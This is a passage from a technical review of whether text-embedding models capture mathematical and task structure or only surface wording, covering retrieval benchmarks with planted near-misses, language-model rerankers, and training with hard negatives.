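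Wen and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 agreed on whether the two problems were equivalent. Equivalence is a much stricter definition of shared structure than having the same solution method. The prompt for near-misses specified changes that require a different method, but the check covered only equivalence, so the original problem's method may still solve some near-misses.

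The query is the original problem, and the corpus contains 117,088 problems and variants. At each level, only that level's version counts as right. The other two equivalent versions stay in the corpus and count as wrong. The usual score is Hit@k, the share of queries with a right answer among the first k results. (Wen and colleagues call it Recall@k, which is the same thing when each query has one right answer.)

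The test covered seven embedding models. Google's gemini-embedding-001 ranked the easy version first for 11.4% of queries, the medium version for 2.5% and the hard version for 0.01%, which is one or two queries in 15,000. No model ranked even the easy version first for more than 15% of queries. But the Google model placed the easy version among the first ten results for 96.9% of queries, the medium version for 91.6% and the hard version for 53.7%. Wen and colleagues blamed the low first-place scores on superficial overlap between texts.

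### How a flipped inequality comes first

In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) measured that overlap. They used 500 of the original problems as queries and ranked the whole corpus for each, with the Google model and with Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The scores are percentages.

| Embedding model | Disguise | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Easy | 12.2 | 89.8 | 97.6 |
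| Gemini | Hard | 0.0 | 10.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen | Easy | 8.6 | 86.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen | Hard | 0.0 | 2.8 | 21.0 |

One of the queries asks for all positive integers n such that √(x − 1) + √(x − 2) + … + √(x − n) < x for every real number x ≥ n. These were the top ten results:

| Rank | Cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | Near-miss: the same text with > in place of < |
| 2 | 0.840 | Near-miss: a product in place of the sum |
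| 3 | 0.831 | Medium version |
| 4 | 0.821 | Easy version, the right answer on the easy test |
| 5 | 0.816 | Near-miss: cube roots in place of square roots |
| 6 to 10 | 0.75 to 0.79 | Variants of other problems |

The top-ranked result differs from the query by one character, which changes the mathematics. The easy version renames n as m and writes the sum with a summation sign, which changes only the appearance. The embedding gives the change in appearance more weight than the change in mathematics.

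This example is typical. For 84% of the queries with Gemini and 89% with Qwen, the top-ranked text was a near-miss written specifically for that query. In at least 95% of the misses, the top-ranked text shared more wording with the query than the right answer did.

The score of 0.0% on hard disguises is less informative than it looks. Every difficulty level uses the same queries and corpus, so the rankings are identical and only the answer counted as correct changes. Gemini ranked a true equivalent first for 74 of the 500 queries (the easy version for 61 and the medium version for 13), but the hard test counts all 74 as misses. The hard version also competes with about five close relatives, two milder versions and three near-misses, which mostly keep more of the original's wording. If all five rank ahead of it, the hard version comes sixth even when it outranks everything else in the corpus.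 This probably explains much of the rise from 10.0% in the top five to 55.4% in the top ten.

Ranking the hard version outside the top ten is better evidence of a real weakness. Only about five of its relatives can rank ahead of it, so about five or more variants of other problems must also have ranked higher. This happened for 45% of queries with Gemini and 79% with Qwen, and the planted near-misses cannot explain these misses.

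When differences in cosine are this small, how a company runs a model can affect retrieval results. Rashid and Kellis ran the same Qwen weights on two services. The two embeddings of a text had an average cosine of 0.995, yet for 17 queries one service placed the hard version in the top ten and the other did not. The reverse happened for one query.

### Household chores with different objects

Rashid and Kellis then repeated the experiment on records of an agent doing chores in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. Each record, called a trajectory, contains an instruction followed by the agent's actions and observations. ALFWorld has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or examining an object under a light. The task type is the structure, and the objects and receptacles (the places where objects go, such as a sofa) are surface features.

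The 336 trajectories came from a 2025 benchmark by Kohar and Krishnan. According to Rashid and Kellis, that benchmark used a language model to judge relevance, and the model's judgements agreed only weakly with people's. Rashid and Kellis replaced the model's judgements with labels based on the fixed templates of the task descriptions. They checked samples of 60 trajectories and 60 queries by hand and found no errors. They also added 78 queries to 40 of the original ones.

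Rashid and Kellis counted an answer as correct only if it shared no object or receptacle with the query. This collection has no deliberately added near-misses. The table gives Hit@1 in per cent for the Qwen and Gemini models and for MiniLM, an older and much smaller model. Chance is the score of a random ranking.

| What counts as right | Chance | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of task | 16.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 50.0 |
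| Same type, different object | 15.3 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| Same type, different object and receptacle | 14.1 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

Rashid and Kellis concluded from the last row that literal words push structural matches down the ranking. The gaps are small given that, with only 118 queries, a random ranking's score would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Qwen's 11.0% is therefore not clearly below chance, although MiniLM's 6.8% probably is.

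A model can also score below chance even if it recognizes the type of task. Suppose the query is "Place a remote control on the sofa" and the first result is a trajectory for putting a remote control in an armchair. The task is the same, but the result counts as a miss because the object is the same too. In Gentner's terms, a result must be analogous to the query rather than literally similar to it. A model that sorted trajectories perfectly by task, and by object within each task, would therefore fail whenever the collection held another trajectory with the same task and object.

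In the first row, about three-quarters of the top results from the two larger models involved the right task. But the models may have found some of those matches through the objects, since some objects, such as potatoes, are heated more often than others. Rashid and Kellis could have separated the effects of task and object better by removing trajectories with the same object from the collection, instead of leaving them in and counting them as wrong.

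### Why shared words help in one test and hurt in the other

To see how much the wording gave away, Rashid and Kellis took each query's top ten results and sorted them again with a deliberately naive reranker. It averages three measures: the share of words two texts have in common, the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and how close they are in length. They measured its effect as the share of the recoverable gap that it closed:

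share = (Hit@1 after − Hit@1 before) / (Hit@10 − Hit@1 before)

A share of 100% means the reranker put a right answer first whenever the top ten contained one, and a negative share means it made the ranking worse.

On the easy mathematical disguises, the reranker widened the gap by 9.1% for Gemini's results and 4.8% for Qwen's, and Hit@1 fell to about 4.4% for both. On the hard disguises, Hit@1 started at zero, so it could not fall, and it did not rise. On the trajectories, where a right answer had to involve a different object, the same reranker closed 36.4% of the gap for Gemini, 25.9% for Qwen and 32.1% for MiniLM.

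The difference comes from how the two tests were built. In MathNet-Retrieve, the equivalent versions are deliberately reworded while the near-misses keep the original's wording, so shared words point to the wrong answer. In ALFWorld, the wording was not controlled, and the verb often names the task. A reranker that used only verbs reproduced most of the gain on the original 40 queries, while one that used the other content words closed at most 12.5% of the gap.

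The effect could easily reverse. In a made-up example, the query is "heat an egg and put it on the table", and the score is the number of words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

| Candidate | All words | Verbs only |
|---|---|---|
| Heat a potato and put it in the fridge (right) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Examine a pillow with the lamp (wrong) | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Cool an egg and put it on the table (planted near-miss) | 0.80 | 0.33 |

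Counting all the words picks the right result only when the last candidate is left out. Adding a similar near-miss for every query would probably make the naive reranker hurt results in ALFWorld too.

Rashid and Kellis therefore recommend the reranker as an easy check on any test of this kind. If it lowers the score, the wording is misleading, and the test measures how well a model resists it. If it raises the score, the wording still carries useful information, and a model can do well without representing much structure. However, a difference in inputs weakens the comparison between the two experiments. For trajectories, the embedding models read the instruction and the whole log of actions, while the naive reranker read only the task description, so some of its gain may come from leaving out the log.

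### Search without planted near-misses

Few real collections contain a copy of each problem with one sign reversed. A model that always retrieves such copies by mistake may still be useful for ordinary search, so searches probably fail more often on MathNet-Retrieve than they would in practice.

Georgiev and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rephrase 1,000 problems by renaming variables, changing the story and altering the notation where possible. An embedding model then had to find each problem's rephrased version in a pool that also held 71,000 other documents. The pool contained only one rephrased version of each problem and no deliberately added near-misses. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the match appeared among the first results.

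| Method | First | Top 4 | Top 16 | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B | 45.4 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 95.1 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 34.1 | 55.8 | 75.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 17.5 | 30.6 | 48.2 | 68.0 |
| BM25 (weighted word matching) | 8.4 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |

The Google model ranked the match first for 34.1% of problems, compared with 11.4% for the easy versions in MathNet-Retrieve and 2.5% for the medium ones. These rephrasings don't seem to have been easier to find, since the model placed only 75.5% of them in the top 16, whereas it had placed more than 90% of MathNet's easy and medium versions in the top ten of a larger corpus. The first-place score was most likely higher because fewer closely related problems could outrank the match.

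Near-misses made the Google model's results worse, but even without them it ranked some other problem ahead of an exact equivalent about two-thirds of the time. ReasonEmbed, which was trained on data that requires reasoning, did better but still failed to rank the equivalent first for more than half of the problems.

The main SABER-Math test asks a broader question. From 283,000 problems with solutions, mostly at high-school level, Georgiev and colleagues chose 1,000 queries and gave each one 150 candidates. Fifty candidates share topics with the query, fifty have similar summaries of the solution, and fifty have both. GPT-OSS-120B then compared candidates two at a time and chose the one more relevant to the query. To save comparisons, the team ran a tournament of 20 rounds that paired candidates with similar records, and turned the results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model:

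P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the relevance scores of candidates i and j. If two candidates score 3 and 1, then under the model the first has a 75% chance of winning a comparison between them. The ratings allow a candidate to be partly relevant, unlike the all-or-nothing scoring of MathNet-Retrieve. On 200 comparisons, the language model's choices matched human judgements 78% of the time, counting ties as half. The two human judges, both members of the team, agreed on 75% of the 20 comparisons they both made.

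The team scored 42 systems by nDCG@10, which is 1 when the ten most relevant candidates come first in the right order. ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B scored 0.710, the Google model 0.616 and BM25 0.416. The highest score, 0.741, came from a much slower system that rewrites the query and reads it together with the candidates. Among recent models, high scores on general search tests predicted performance on this test less well. Microsoft's Harrier-27b scored highest of these models on MTEB, a widely used general benchmark, but only 0.608 here.

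These results are less informative about wording versus structure than those from the search for rephrased problems, because SABER-Math counts a shared topic as one form of relevance. Candidates chosen only for their topic received ratings almost as high as those chosen only for their solution, so a model could get much of its score by recognizing topics. Georgiev and colleagues also compared how models use formulas and ordinary words. The weaker models tended to rely more on formulas without capturing the formulas' meaning, so notation can be a surface feature, just as a story detail such as a baker can.

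### Language models as rerankers

An embedding model compresses each text separately, without access to the texts it will be compared with. A language model can read the query and the candidates together, which should make a flipped sign easier to detect. Rashid and Kellis gave the top ten results to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and moved each model's choice to first place. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed. For the trajectories, a correct answer had to involve a different object.

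| Reranker | Hard disguises, Gemini's results | Hard disguises, Qwen's results | Trajectories, Gemini's results | Trajectories, Qwen's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 42.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.5 | 18.1 | 75.8 | 68.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

Every share is positive, but on the hard disguises, a reranker that picked one of the ten results at random would close 10% of the gap, because Hit@1 began at zero. GLM did no better than this random baseline on Gemini's results, and Haiku did worse on both sets.

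On the easy disguises, by contrast, Haiku was the best of the three and closed 58.1% and 63.3% of the gap. Its Hit@1 on Gemini's results rose from 12.2% to about 62%, compared with 3% for the hard versions. The scoring can explain this difference. Rashid and Kellis asked which candidate relies on the same technique as the query and stated that exactly one does, but a list usually contained several equivalent versions. The easy and hard tests used the same query and candidates. Haiku mostly chose the easy version, which correctly answers the question but counts as a miss on the hard test.

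Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's shares on the easy disguises to 44.7% and 55.4% and lowered those on the hard ones to 22.7% and 26.7%, which fits this explanation. Rashid and Kellis noticed that Gemini sometimes chose a candidate it described as "a direct restatement" of the query. They suspected that longer reasoning made Gemini more likely to choose the most recognizable version, but did not confirm this.

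The trajectories have a similar problem. Between 72% and 88% of the rerankers' remaining errors were trajectories with the right task but the same object as the query, so the rerankers had largely solved the structural part of the test. These trajectories counted as errors because the scoring required a different object, but the prompt said only that the object might differ.

Rashid and Kellis also told every reranker to ignore shared names, wording and settings. They did not run the same prompt without this instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped.

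Some of the recovery in mathematics may come from memory. If a famous problem and its solution were in a language model's training data, the model could recognize the technique without working it out. Rashid and Kellis compared 57 problems from well-known competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the other 443. When Gemini reranked the results from Gemini's embedding model on the hard disguises, the gain was 19.8 points larger for the famous problems, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 33.2. The other five combinations of reranker and embedding model also gained more on the famous problems, but their intervals all included zero. Famous problems may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison can't prove memorization. Gemini may have had a further advantage because a model from the same family wrote the disguises and near-misses.

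### Whether better search helped to solve problems

People usually search for a similar problem because its solution may help with a new one. Wen and colleagues tested whether it does, using 35 olympiad problems. Experts paired each problem with another that shares a lemma or an idea. In one pair, the first problem is to prove that a product of 2,014 consecutive integers can never equal a product of 4,028 consecutive integers. In the second problem, one person multiplies a billion consecutive numbers and another multiplies two million, and the task is to prove that their results differ.

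Each model tried the problems without an example, with a problem and solution retrieved by the Google embedding model, and with the problem the experts chose and its solution. The scores below are percentages given by human graders.

| Model | Alone | Found by embedding | Chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 84.8 | 89.5 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.1 | 92.9 | 87.5 |

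DeepSeek's gain of 12.5 points from the experts' choice amounts to about four of the 35 problems, and most of these scores have standard errors of 4 to 7 points. When language models did the grading, GPT-5's gain of almost 10 points became a loss of about 1. The results fit a real benefit from structural matches, but 35 problems are too few to establish it.

Rashid and Kellis tested DeepSeek-v4-flash on 210 problems. The model tried each problem without help, with an equivalent problem and its solution, and with a deliberately bad search result, which was a problem that looked similar but had a different structure. Its accuracy was between 67% and 70% in all three conditions.

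Compared with no help, the equivalent problem corrected 10 wrong answers and spoiled 13 right ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.678). The bad result corrected 8 answers and spoiled 11 (p = 0.648), so each kind of help lowered the number of correct answers by three. The paper's abstract reports p = 0.678 for a comparison between ideal and bad search, but the test compares ideal search with no search. Rashid and Kellis did not report a direct test between the ideal and bad results, although the equal net losses give no sign of a difference.

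They traced the lack of effect to the limit on the solver's answer length. The solver reached this limit on about 31% of the problems in every condition. Without help, it finished 146 answers, and 144 were right. On the 127 problems it finished in all three conditions, its accuracy was at least 97.6% in each. The overall accuracy of about 70% therefore mostly measured whether answers fit within the limit, and there was almost nothing left to improve on the problems the solver could finish.

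That explains the finished problems better than the unfinished ones. The solution to an equivalent problem should have given the solver a shorter route to the answer, yet the solver ran out of space just as often and solved only 10 of the 64 problems it had failed alone. It may not have detected the equivalence, or it may have worked everything out again anyway. An experiment with a higher limit and problems that the solver finishes but gets wrong would be a fairer test of whether structural search helps.

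## Embedding models retrained to match structure, 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in these retrieval tests had learned to match questions with pages that answer them. Training on pairs from a different source might make a model less dependent on wording. Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, took their pairs from theorems written in both English and computer code, and named the retrained models MathLeap.

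### One theorem in Lean and in English

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check the proofs. An existing dataset gives two formal versions and an English summary of each statement in mathlib, Lean's main library. Ye and colleagues added a fourth version, a rewording of the English summary, for about 85% of the training statements. One small language model split the summary into assumptions and conclusions, and another changed the sentence structure or the letters used for variables.

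A simple made-up case shows how different the versions can look:

- **Lean.** ∀ (a b : ℕ), a + b = b + a
- **English.** Addition of natural numbers is commutative.
- **Rephrasing.** For any natural numbers m and n, the sums m + n and n + m are equal.

The team retrained two general embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B (which Rashid and Kellis had also tested) and Octen-Embedding-8B. The training set had 118,334 statements, each in three or four versions. Versions of the same statement were positives for one another, and the other statements in a batch of 16 supplied the negatives. The loss was a form of InfoNCE with a temperature of 0.05.

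Ye and colleagues expected that aligning such different forms would make the embeddings reflect the mathematics. But a network could match many of the training pairs by topic. The Lean and English versions of a theorem about groups both mention groups, while most of the 15 other statements in the batch concern something else. The pairs also seldom connect two subfields, because all versions of a theorem describe the same library entry.

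### Equivalent statements from different subfields

The team's own test, MELD, does cross subfields. It has 270 pairs of equivalent statements, 30 from each of nine pairs of subfields, such as vector spaces and modules, or graph theory and linear algebra. One pair of statements describes the identity map. In set theory, it is the map that sends every element of a set A to itself. In category theory, it is an arrow from A to A that leaves any other arrow unchanged when the two are combined, which for sets is the same map.

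Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs. The team then reviewed them by hand and made the wording of the two statements less alike, and GPT-5.5 checked that the statements were valid and equivalent. The material comes from basic graduate courses, so the test's difficulty should not come from obscure mathematics.

An embedding model has to find each statement's partner among the other 539. Random guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time. There are no deliberate near-misses, but 29 other statements come from the same side of the same pair of subfields as the statement being matched, so a model that sorts by terminology will often rank those first. The table includes four other tests. Recall is in per cent.

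| Test | Qwen | MathLeap from Qwen | Octen | MathLeap from Octen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD, Recall@1 | 17.0 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 28.9 |
| MELD, Recall@10 | 63.0 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| Lean statement from its English description, Recall@1 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Search in mathlib, nDCG@10 | 0.559 | 0.653 | 0.653 | 0.667 |
| Duplicate questions on MathOverflow, nDCG@10 | 0.859 | 0.821 | 0.855 | 0.816 |
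| Lean theorems needed for a proof step, nDCG@10 | 0.136 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.103 |

The Qwen model's gain on MELD is evidence that MathLeap's training transfers. The model ranked the partner first in about 55 more of the 540 searches, although MELD has no Lean code and its pairs cross subfields in a way the training pairs did not. The Octen model ranked the partner first in only about 21 more searches, and its Recall@10 fell slightly. Ye and colleagues write that both MathLeap models beat every other model on each measure, but their table shows the original Octen ahead of MathLeap-Octen on Recall@10.

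Without any MathLeap training, Octen scored 8 points higher than Qwen, so the choice of general model mattered almost as much as the retraining. Even the best model ranked another statement above the equivalent one in 71% of searches.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the training helped. For example, the paper reports no model trained only on English summaries and their rephrasings, so the gain on MELD could come from the Lean code, the rephrasings, or more training on mathematical text.

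### What the retraining cost

MathLeap lost on the two tests at the bottom of the table, the proof-step test and MathOverflow. Ye and colleagues suspect that their models became over-specialized. The proof-step queries are unfinished Lean proofs, and the training set contained none. For MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians ask research questions, they suggest that finding duplicates requires a broader understanding of language than theorem statements provide.

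The decline on MathOverflow is the more troubling for a structural embedding, because two people who ask the same question in their own words produce something very like a MELD pair, except that no language model wrote it. MathLeap became better at matching tidy, machine-written statements but worse at matching questions that people had posted. The two tests differ in other ways, since duplicate questions can share much of their wording, but a model that had learned equivalence in general should not have become worse at either.

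Language models generated both the training rephrasings and MELD. The team acknowledges that some errors may remain despite its checks. Generated text may also have more uniform phrasing, which could make it easier to match than text by many different people.

### Rules that helped to solve a problem

*ReasonIR* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write its training data, which paired queries that require reasoning with negatives that look relevant but don't help. These pairs depend on how well the language model distinguishes text that helps from text that doesn't.

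In *InsightEmb*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) tested helpfulness by experiment. Their embedding model matches a situation with a general rule, or "insight", that may share no words with it. For example, if a problem asks for the chance of drawing at least one red ball, the useful rule is to work out the chance of drawing none and subtract it from one.

To label the pairs, Chung and colleagues had a language model attempt each mathematics problem five times and distilled candidate rules from the attempts. They then gave the model a problem together with a rule, and labeled the rule a positive if it raised the success rate on that problem and a negative otherwise. This gave 11,950 training pairs. A second stage added 2,896 examples that matched problems with structurally similar solved problems.

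The labels are noisy because the team tried each rule only once on each problem. If the model solves a problem half the time and a rule makes no difference, its one attempt with that rule still has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the rule may then count as helpful. A useful rule can also fail its only trial by chance and be labeled a negative.

In a demanding transfer test, the embedding model, trained only on mathematics, chose rules for an agent in ALFWorld (the simulated household), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simulated experiments). The agent, a small Qwen language model, received the top-ranked rule or set of rules before each action. The table shows the share of tasks completed in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and the average score out of 100 in WebShop.

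| What the agent received | Chosen by | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | – | 52.9 | 31.0 | 2.4 |
| A set of rules | Original model | 54.3 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| A set of rules | InsightEmb | 60.7 | 31.7 | 8.0 |
| One rule | Original model | 55.0 | 28.3 | 7.4 |
| One rule | InsightEmb | 59.3 | 32.1 | 10.2 |

InsightEmb did better than the original model in all six comparisons, though some margins are small. The ALFWorld percentages imply 140 tasks, so the gains there are nine and six tasks. In WebShop, the agent did worse with the original model's rules than with no rules, and about as well with InsightEmb's rules as with none.

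An ALFWorld task to put a hot potato in the fridge illustrates the training's intended effect. The original model retrieved a rule about heating before the agent had found a potato. InsightEmb retrieved a rule about where to search, which the agent needed at that point.

The team also trained an embedding model on 21,318 pairs from ALFWorld itself. With that model's rules, the agent completed 57.9% of the household tasks, two to four tasks fewer than with the mathematics-trained model. This difference is too small to show that mathematics pairs are better training data, but it is striking that they did no worse.

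The reverse test makes the explanation less clear. Chung and colleagues tested both models on finding the right rule for algebra problems, a topic absent from both training sets. Accuracy was 86.7% with the original model, 88.2% after training on other areas of mathematics and 87.8% after training on household tasks. Household tasks helped almost as much as mathematics, so the gains may come from a general skill of matching a situation with a piece of advice and have little to do with the shared structure of particular problems.

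Chung and colleagues also used ReasonIR to choose rules in ALFWorld and WebShop. Averaged over single rules and sets, the agent did better with InsightEmb than with ReasonIR, whether it received one, three or five results. However, ReasonIR has about twice as many parameters and starts from a Llama model, not a Qwen model like InsightEmb's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training pairs.

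### Students' solutions without structural labels

Pradhan, Prihar and Ottmar (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Solution Strategies*, used data from a game in which seventh-grade pupils transform one algebraic expression into another. A pupil might turn 11 + 55 + y + 89 + 45 into 100 + y + 100 by adding 11 and 89, then 55 and 45. The researchers used neither generated problems nor labels.

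A pretrained network embeds each expression, and subtracting each embedding from the next gives a vector for the step between them. Zhou's team had used the same subtraction to compare the logic of derivations. The method here aims to produce similar vectors for the step from x + 1 + 1 to x + 2 and the step from y + 5 + 5 to y + 10. In a two-dimensional plot of ten problems, the original embeddings clustered by problem, while the step vectors clustered by operation.

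A second network then turns the whole series of steps into one embedding. To make a positive pair, it processes the same solution twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the loss pulls the two resulting embeddings together. The other solutions in the batch are the negatives. Two different solutions are never paired as positives, even when they use the same strategy.

Pradhan and colleagues tested the embeddings with probes and compared them with a plain average of the pretrained network's embeddings. The table gives the results for their best version, in per cent.

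| What the probe had to recover | Plain average | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations occur (F1) | 80.9 | 86.1 |
| The operations in order (accuracy) | 71.6 | 77.0 |
| Whether the solution was optimal, longer than necessary or unfinished (F1) | 96.0 | 88.9 |

The training made operations easier to recover but made efficiency harder to recover. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the loss may have pushed apart solutions of similar efficiency because they were in the same batch.

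Despite the title, the study does not test transfer to another game or type of exercise. The probes use labels from the same platform. The improvement in operations may partly come from the switch to step vectors, since the paper does not report probe results for contrastive training without that switch. Pupils whose solutions lay closer to the most common optimal one had higher test scores later, after accounting for earlier scores. This suggests the embedding is useful for studying pupils, but it is a correlation within the same group.

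### Four ways to choose the negatives

None of these projects isolates what the negatives contribute. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) come much closer in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, which examines whether two answers to a question state the same fact. "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" agree, while "The capital of France is Madrid" contradicts the first sentence despite having nearly the same wording. When the researchers changed only the key fact in an answer, an ordinary embedding model still gave the two versions an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

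A language model generated several answers to each training question, and another model judged which were correct. Two correct answers formed a positive pair. The negative was a wrong answer to the same question, which usually shares the topic and much of the wording of the correct answers. The loss was the triplet margin loss with a margin of 0.2.

The test uses the embeddings to detect unreliable answers. A language model answers each question 20 times, and widely spread embeddings indicate uncertainty. Hoche and colleagues scored the test by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. They averaged AUROC over 18 combinations of model and dataset, none of which they had used in training.

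| Negatives in training | Mean AUROC | WebQuestions | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive training at all | 0.679 | 0.554 | 0.705 |
| None, positive pairs only | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.610 |
| Answers to other questions | 0.705 | 0.618 | 0.697 |
| Wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 | 0.741 | 0.741 |

Training on positive pairs alone lowered the average score, probably because a network can fit them by giving every answer nearly the same embedding. This version also used a different loss, which may explain part of the drop. Random negatives added 0.026 to the untrained model's score and same-question negatives added 0.080, so about two-thirds of the improvement depended on negatives that shared the anchor's topic. The encoder, training questions and positives stayed the same, which makes this the cleanest recent evidence that near-miss negatives help.

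The encoder may have learned simply to group correct answers together and scatter wrong ones. That would also do well on this test, because every positive pair contains two correct answers and every negative is wrong. The team replies that the encoder never receives a label for correctness, and reports cosines of 0.975 for two wordings of "Paris" and 0.980 for two wordings of "Madrid", but this evidence comes from only one question. Still, a small encoder is unlikely to identify most of the right answers in six new datasets, so recognizing correct answers probably can't explain the whole gain.

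### Near-misses that helped and near-misses that did not

Ye and colleagues had also tried training with near-misses, but had the opposite result: MathLeap got worse, so they dropped them. A small language model had written three near-misses for each theorem, for instance by leaving out a necessary assumption or reversing a product whose order matters. The paper gives no figures for the decline and does not establish its cause.

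Part of the explanation may be which distinctions the other negatives already teach. Tan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Can Motion-Language Models Ground Structure?*, studied models that match recordings of human movement with captions. Their benchmark, STRIDE, changes one thing in a caption at a time: the order of events, left and right, or the action itself. A model could prefer the original caption merely because it reads better, so the team also tested each pair of captions with an unrelated movement:

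Δ = (accuracy − bias) / (1 − bias)

Here, bias is how often the model prefers the original caption when the movement is unrelated to it. The model TMR chose correctly between left and right 72.8% of the time and had a bias of 52.7%. Its Δ was therefore 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the movement gave no help.

The team then added altered captions and movements to the ordinary negatives. For TMR, Δ rose from 0.416 to 0.536 on the order of events, but only from 0.424 to 0.435 on left and right. For a model trained on longer captions, it rose from 0.927 to 0.935 on the order of events and from 0.435 to 0.496 on left and right. Gains on the action itself were limited, and some models got worse.

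Tan and colleagues suggest that ordinary negatives already trained models to distinguish actions. A random caption usually describes a different action, such as walking instead of running, but few batches contain the same movement with left and right swapped. The left-right results only partly fit this explanation, because TMR's gain was tiny. The added negatives also alter captions in the same broad ways as the benchmark, so the gains don't show that the models learned structure beyond those kinds of change.

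*CA-HNM* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) addresses searches for teaching material. An ordinary search for "beginner SQL joins" may return a text on advanced SQL optimization, which is close in topic but wrong in content and level. The method takes the top search results and keeps as negatives those that conflict with a map of the subject. For example, a result qualifies if it covers a prerequisite or a broader concept and shows too little evidence of covering the target.

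As a control, the team chose other negatives from nearly the same positions in the search results without using the map. They used two collections, two embedding models (BGE and E5) and two losses, and averaged ten training runs for each. "InfoNCE" below means the variant that MathLeap used. The scores are nDCG@10.

| Collection and model | Loss | Random | Top search results | Same rank, no map | Conflict with the map |
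|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course-Skill Atlas, BGE | InfoNCE | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| | Triplet | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| Course-Skill Atlas, E5 | InfoNCE | 0.178 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| | Triplet | 0.071 | 0.016 | 0.204 | 0.295 |
| MOOCCubeX, BGE | InfoNCE | 0.328 | 0.302 | 0.155 | 0.172 |
| | Triplet | 0.335 | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.247 |
| MOOCCubeX, E5 | InfoNCE | 0.366 | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
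| | Triplet | 0.393 | 0.176 | 0.069 | 0.096 |

With the triplet loss, conflicting negatives did better than equally ranked ones in all four settings, and the 95% interval excluded zero in three. With InfoNCE, they did better in two of four, and only one interval excluded zero. Lê and colleagues suggest that the choice of negative matters less with InfoNCE because it also uses the rest of the batch, while the triplet loss depends entirely on the chosen negative, but they did not test this directly.

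In seven of the eight settings in the table, however, random negatives or the top search results did better than conflicting negatives, often by a wide margin. A search has to rank a whole collection, most of it unrelated to the query, so training only on negatives that resemble the query does little to teach a model to reject the rest. In the setting with MOOCCubeX, BGE and InfoNCE, mixing the conflicting negatives with random ones and ordinary search results raised the score from 0.172 to 0.303. Replacing the conflicting negatives in that mixture with equally ranked ones lowered the score by less than 0.01.

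It is also uncertain whether the map itself improved the scores. BGE trained with InfoNCE scored higher on Course-Skill Atlas when the map's relations were scrambled than with the true map, although scrambling also changes which results qualify as negatives. All the scores come from development data, which includes only 32 queries for Course-Skill Atlas.

### Structural twins among the negatives

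Another risk of choosing negatives from search results is that some are false negatives, meaning they are really positives. In a structural embedding, a false negative is an item that has the same structure as the query but was not labelled as a match, so the loss pushes the two apart.

Suppose the baker's division problem is the anchor, the runner's problem is its positive, and the batch also contains this problem: "A gardener plants 36 bulbs in 4 equal rows. How many bulbs are in each row?" Its equation is also x = a ÷ b, but the loss treats it as a negative. If the runner's and gardener's problems each have a cosine of 0.40 to the anchor, the water tank problem has 0.05, and τ is 0.1, the loss pulls the runner's problem closer with a slope of 5.07 and pushes the gardener's away with a slope of 4.93.

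The conflict remains even when the embeddings improve. If training brings both twins to a cosine of 0.90, the loss is still 0.69, and moving the gardener back to 0.40 lowers it to 0.007. The runner and the gardener have the same equations, so the network can only separate them by surface features. One missing label can therefore train the network to encode surface features, even though the objective is meant to teach structure.

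How often the loss pushes apart two examples with the same structure depends on how structure is defined. MathLeap's batches of 16 will seldom contain two equivalent theorems. With 16 equally common equations, a random batch of that size contains an average of almost one unlabelled match for each anchor. In the study of pupils' algebra, 81,306 solutions share at most 28,573 different sequences of operations, so many solutions have the same sequence as another, and the loss pushes them apart whenever they land in the same batch.

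Searching for hard negatives increases the risk of false negatives, because the search selects the unlabelled items closest to the anchor, and the better an embedding reflects structure, the more of those items will be twins. This may partly explain why random negatives did so well in Lê's experiments. It could also explain some of the subject map's advantage, because that method discards any result with clear evidence of covering the target concept, while the equally ranked control keeps it. The benefit would then come as much from removing false negatives as from finding informative negatives.

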